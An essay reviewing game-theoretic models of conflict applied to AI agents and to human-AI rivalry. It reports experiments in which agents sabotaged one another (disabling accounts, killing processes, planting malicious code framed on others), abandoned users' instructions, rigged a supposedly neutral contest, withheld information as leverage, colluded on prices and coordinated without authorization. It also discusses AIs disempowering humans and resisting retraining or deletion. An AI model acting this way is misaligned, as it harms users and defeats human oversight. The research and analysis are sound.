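Most of the models behind these remedies describe states, and AI agents differ from states in many ways. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for using the models anyway. Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit, do not require the players to be governments. But Clifton expects AI to change how well players can make commitments, modify themselves and predict one another, so the models will need revision.

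Clifton uses "greed" and "fear" for what Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the predatory and preemptive motives. Greed is the gain from defecting against a partner who cooperates, and fear is the gain from defecting against one who defects. If neither is positive, the game is not a social dilemma, and even a very suspicious player gains nothing by defecting.

Simulating a war instead of fighting it is an idea from the research on war that might suit software better than governments. Suppose two countries want an island that they cannot divide and that is worth 10 to each of them. One has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 2 by fighting whoever wins, so fighting is worth an average of 5 to the stronger country and 1 to the weaker. In an example that Clifton takes from Powell, they instead run a war simulator that both trust and give the island to the winner. With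 the same odds, the simulation is worth 7 to the stronger country and 3 to the weaker. It only settles the dispute if the loser accepts the result, so the commitment problem remains.

### Seven assumptions about the players

Most of what the models assume about the players fits AI agents less well than it fits states.

| Assumption | States | AI agents | Fit for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable preferences** | Usually change over years | Can change with a new prompt or retraining | Worse |
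| **Self-interest** | Usually put their own security first | Mostly pursue goals that others give them | Worse |
| **Fear of destruction** | May never recover from defeat | Can restart from a copy | Worse |
| **Memory** | Keep archives and institutions | Often start each session with none, but can keep exact logs | Worse by default |
| **Ability to bear costs** | Have money, land and armies to lose | Own nothing | Worse |
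| **Speed** | Take days or years to respond | Take seconds | Better between agents, worse for human oversight |
| **No higher authority** | Have no world government | Have owners, platforms and courts above them | Worse |

Knowing a player's type is useful only if the type stays the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that the behavior of current LLM agents depends heavily on context, including wording unrelated to the payoffs.

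**Retraining**, like new instructions, can suddenly change an agent's type, making what others know about it out of date. But it also offers a remedy if Alder shows Birch that Birch's agent is hostile. Birch can retrain the agent, which is far easier than changing a government's aims.

If Birch runs many **copies** of an agent with the same instructions, Alder can learn a good deal about all of them by testing one. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. The models of misperception treat errors as independent, but if a hundred copies misread the same kind of file, they could all start retaliating at once.

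Copying weakens reputation too, because Birch can replace an agent that has a bad record with a copy under a new name. Alder should therefore keep records on Birch as well as on Birch's agent.

**Owners** bear most of the costs. An agent that owns nothing cannot pay a fine or lose a deposit, so contracts and many costly signals work only if Alder or Birch pays. The firm also bears most of the loss when its agent cooperates and the other does not. In these respects the firms resemble states, and the agents resemble diplomats whom their governments can replace at any time.

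Agents may also have less to fear than states. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanent harm. An agent with long-term goals would have more reason to fear retraining than a temporary shutdown, because retraining could leave it running but with different goals. The offensive realists' premise that survival comes first therefore fits most agents poorly, though it may hold for some of their owners.

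Speed helps agents cooperate, as it helped the students in the 60-second games, but it also lets conflicts between agents develop faster than the people supervising them can respond. When Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

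The assumption that there is no higher authority fits agents that work for rival governments better than agents that work for two firms under the same courts. Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have their own equivalents of courts, reputations or colleagues who remember them.

### What simple games leave out

The 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues gives partial support to the models of states. Of the seven risk factors it names, three fit those models: private information, problems of commitment and trust, and agents that destabilize one another by adapting, much as in a spiral of fear. The other four have little counterpart in a game between two states:

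- small changes in a network that have large effects
- competition that favors undesirable behavior
- goals or abilities that appear only in groups of agents
- new kinds of security weakness

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is more critical of experiments in which LLM agents play simple games. Agents know the classic games from their training data, and they may behave differently if they recognize a test. They may also pursue goals too poorly for their choices to reveal any intention. An agent that cooperates only because it overlooked a chance to exploit its partner gives false reassurance about more capable agents. This last objection is somewhat weaker now, because the recent models in CoopEval almost always defected when the payoffs favored defection.

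The foundation proposes studying one property of agents at a time. Researchers would find out how the property affects interactions, and separately measure to what extent agents have it. The foundation's list of properties includes what an agent assumes about strangers, whether it keeps commitments even when that harms its own interests, and whether it wants to end up ahead of others. Researchers would then use games to test predictions based on these properties. The approach could fail if the list omits an important property or defines one badly.

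### Is suspicion the cause?

Suspicion plays a part in some failures. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate a program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and planted harmful code that seemed to come from another agent.

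The agents were wrong about one another's motives, because each was only following its instructions. But their goals did conflict, so understanding one another better could stop the sabotage without settling whose version to use.

The outcome depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest, much like Clifton's simulated war, to see which version performed best, and the losers gave way. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions, so these truces did not serve every user.

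### Withholding help that costs nothing

In other cases, suspicion explains very little. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a setting where the sender lost nothing by sharing information. In Clifton's terms, both greed and fear were zero.

Ten agents running on the same model worked through 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. A public directory showed which agents held each piece. Requests and replies were free, and agents kept a copy of any piece they sent. The instructions told the agents to cooperate and maximize the whole group's revenue. For comparison, a simple program completed 204 tasks on average by asking, answering and submitting as soon as it could.

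To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to answer. With automatic replies, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows the agents' output as a share of the simple program's output.

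| Model | Ordinary play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the job almost perfectly when it received the information it asked for, but its agents did not reliably share that information with one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared information reliably but did the job less well when they had it.

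About 39 percent of o3's private written thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep the information it needed, but senders always kept a copy of what they sent. These agents seem to have misunderstood what kind of game they were in.

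These tests only partly separate unwillingness from incompetence. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, yet it completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests. The software asked every holder of each missing piece in every round, and some agents may have handled so many requests badly without meaning to refuse.

The researchers also tested three remedies:

- **A protocol** told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as possible. GPT-5-mini's output rose from 39 to 77 percent of the simple program's, and o3's from 17 to 31 percent.
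- **A bonus** paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a completed task earned. It raised o3's output to 49 percent and GPT-5-mini's to 67 percent.
- **Hiding other agents' earnings** raised output by more than a fifth for five of the eight models, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 percent. The gains may mean that some agents were trying to beat the others. But this version also removed the agents' memory of their earlier thoughts, so the cause is unclear.

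The results only loosely fit Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that protocols help agents that lack competence and bonuses help unwilling ones. GPT-5-mini's main problem was unwillingness, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did, perhaps because the protocol also included an instruction to share. The results also don't show that more capable models cooperate less. Capability and output were almost uncorrelated across the eight models, all from 2025.

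This matters when Birch's agent ignores a request from Alder's agent. Suppose 10 percent of agents are hostile and never answer, while benign agents ignore 40 percent of requests, about as many as o3 did. After one ignored request, the chance that Birch's agent is hostile is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 22 percent. That is below the limit of one third that follows from g = 0.5 and l = 1, so it would not by itself stop Alder's agent from cooperating. But the chance that Birch's agent will also ignore the next request is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.4, or 53 percent, which is well above the limit. Proof of good motives would still leave a 40 percent chance of no answer, so a clear protocol or a small payment may do more good.

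### Too much trust and unwanted cooperation

Agents can also be too willing to help. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) paired an agent that held sensitive information with one that needed part of it, such as a team's total payroll but not each person's salary. When they raised the first agent's trust setting from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of exchanges in which it revealed more than necessary rose from 5 to 41 percent with a GPT model and from 5 to 71 percent with Llama-3-8B.

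Part of this increase follows from the design, because a higher trust setting also loosened the rules on refusing requests and giving details. Xu and colleagues report that more trust also made tasks succeed more often, but the success rates they give for Llama match its disclosure rates, so it is hard to tell how much trust helped. Dividing the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's disclosure rate at high trust to 38 percent, and adding a supervising agent cut it to 36 percent.

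Trust in this sense differs from t, the probability that the partner is benign. Alder's agent can be certain that Birch's agent is benign and still send only the records that concern the intruder.

Anthropic tested whether agents can tell which agents to believe. In one task, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5 but fell to 62 percent for the Sonnet models. In another task, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts available to all four favored the worse option, while facts available to only one agent favored the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups using other models. Trusting other agents' reports more would probably improve results in the second task but worsen them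 in the first.

Cooperation among AI agents is sometimes harmful. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a third kind of failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents coordinated without authorization, according to the evaluation group METR.

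### Humans and AIs as rival powers

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies these models to conflict between humans and AIs. It considers future AIs that have their own goals, reason strategically, and might defeat humans but would not be certain to. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from the company's therefore has reason to resist, and humans have reason to act before it does. In the table below, defecting means trying to permanently disempower the other side.

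| | AIs cooperate | AIs defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans defect** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

With these invented payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides attack. Threatening AIs with punishment adds little deterrence, because they already expect humans to delete them. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Humans would lose whatever AIs gained from the right, so AIs could not count on humans to keep honoring it.

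They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 a side gets by attacking when the other doesn't. The rights then work as a commitment, because each side does better by respecting them as long as the other does too.

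Salib and Goldstein point out that this turns the game into a stag hunt, so suspicion matters again. If q is the chance that the other side attacks and lasting trade is worth V, cooperating is worth (1 − q)V and attacking is worth (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000. With V at 6,000, cooperating is better only if q is below 50 percent. With V at 10,000, the limit is 83 percent.

The figure of 1,667 trades also depends on valuing a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but this is true only if the discounting is very light. If each trade is worth 99.9 percent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000. Trade beats attack only if each trade is worth more than 99.94 percent as much as the one before. Sides that trade every day meet this threshold if they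 value next year at more than about 80 percent of this year, but sides that trade once a month must value it at more than 99 percent.

Trade must also remain worthwhile as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it may gain more by taking the energy for itself than by trading.

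Contracts and property could make AIs more powerful as well as more cooperative. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Even with these limits, an AI that is growing stronger may be unable to promise that it will still prefer trade later, which is Powell's commitment problem.

The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein think many copies of one AI could act as a single player if they had the same goals. In Anthropic's experiment, however, copies of the same model fought one another when they had different instructions. Humans are divided too. A company that frees its AI loses the AI's earnings, while everyone shares the benefits of peace, so companies are unlikely to free their AIs voluntarily.

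The starting point may also be more favorable to peace than a prisoner's dilemma. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a peaceful equilibrium if the AI expects to do worse by confronting humans than by cooperating with them. If it expects to do at least as well by confronting them, the only equilibrium is conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

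*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights would not prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous one, because the law already balances rights against one another and sets procedures for limiting them. But an AI has less reason to rely on its rights if humans can easily shut it down. Requiring a court to approve each shutdown would make the rights more credible but would slow down emergency shutdowns.
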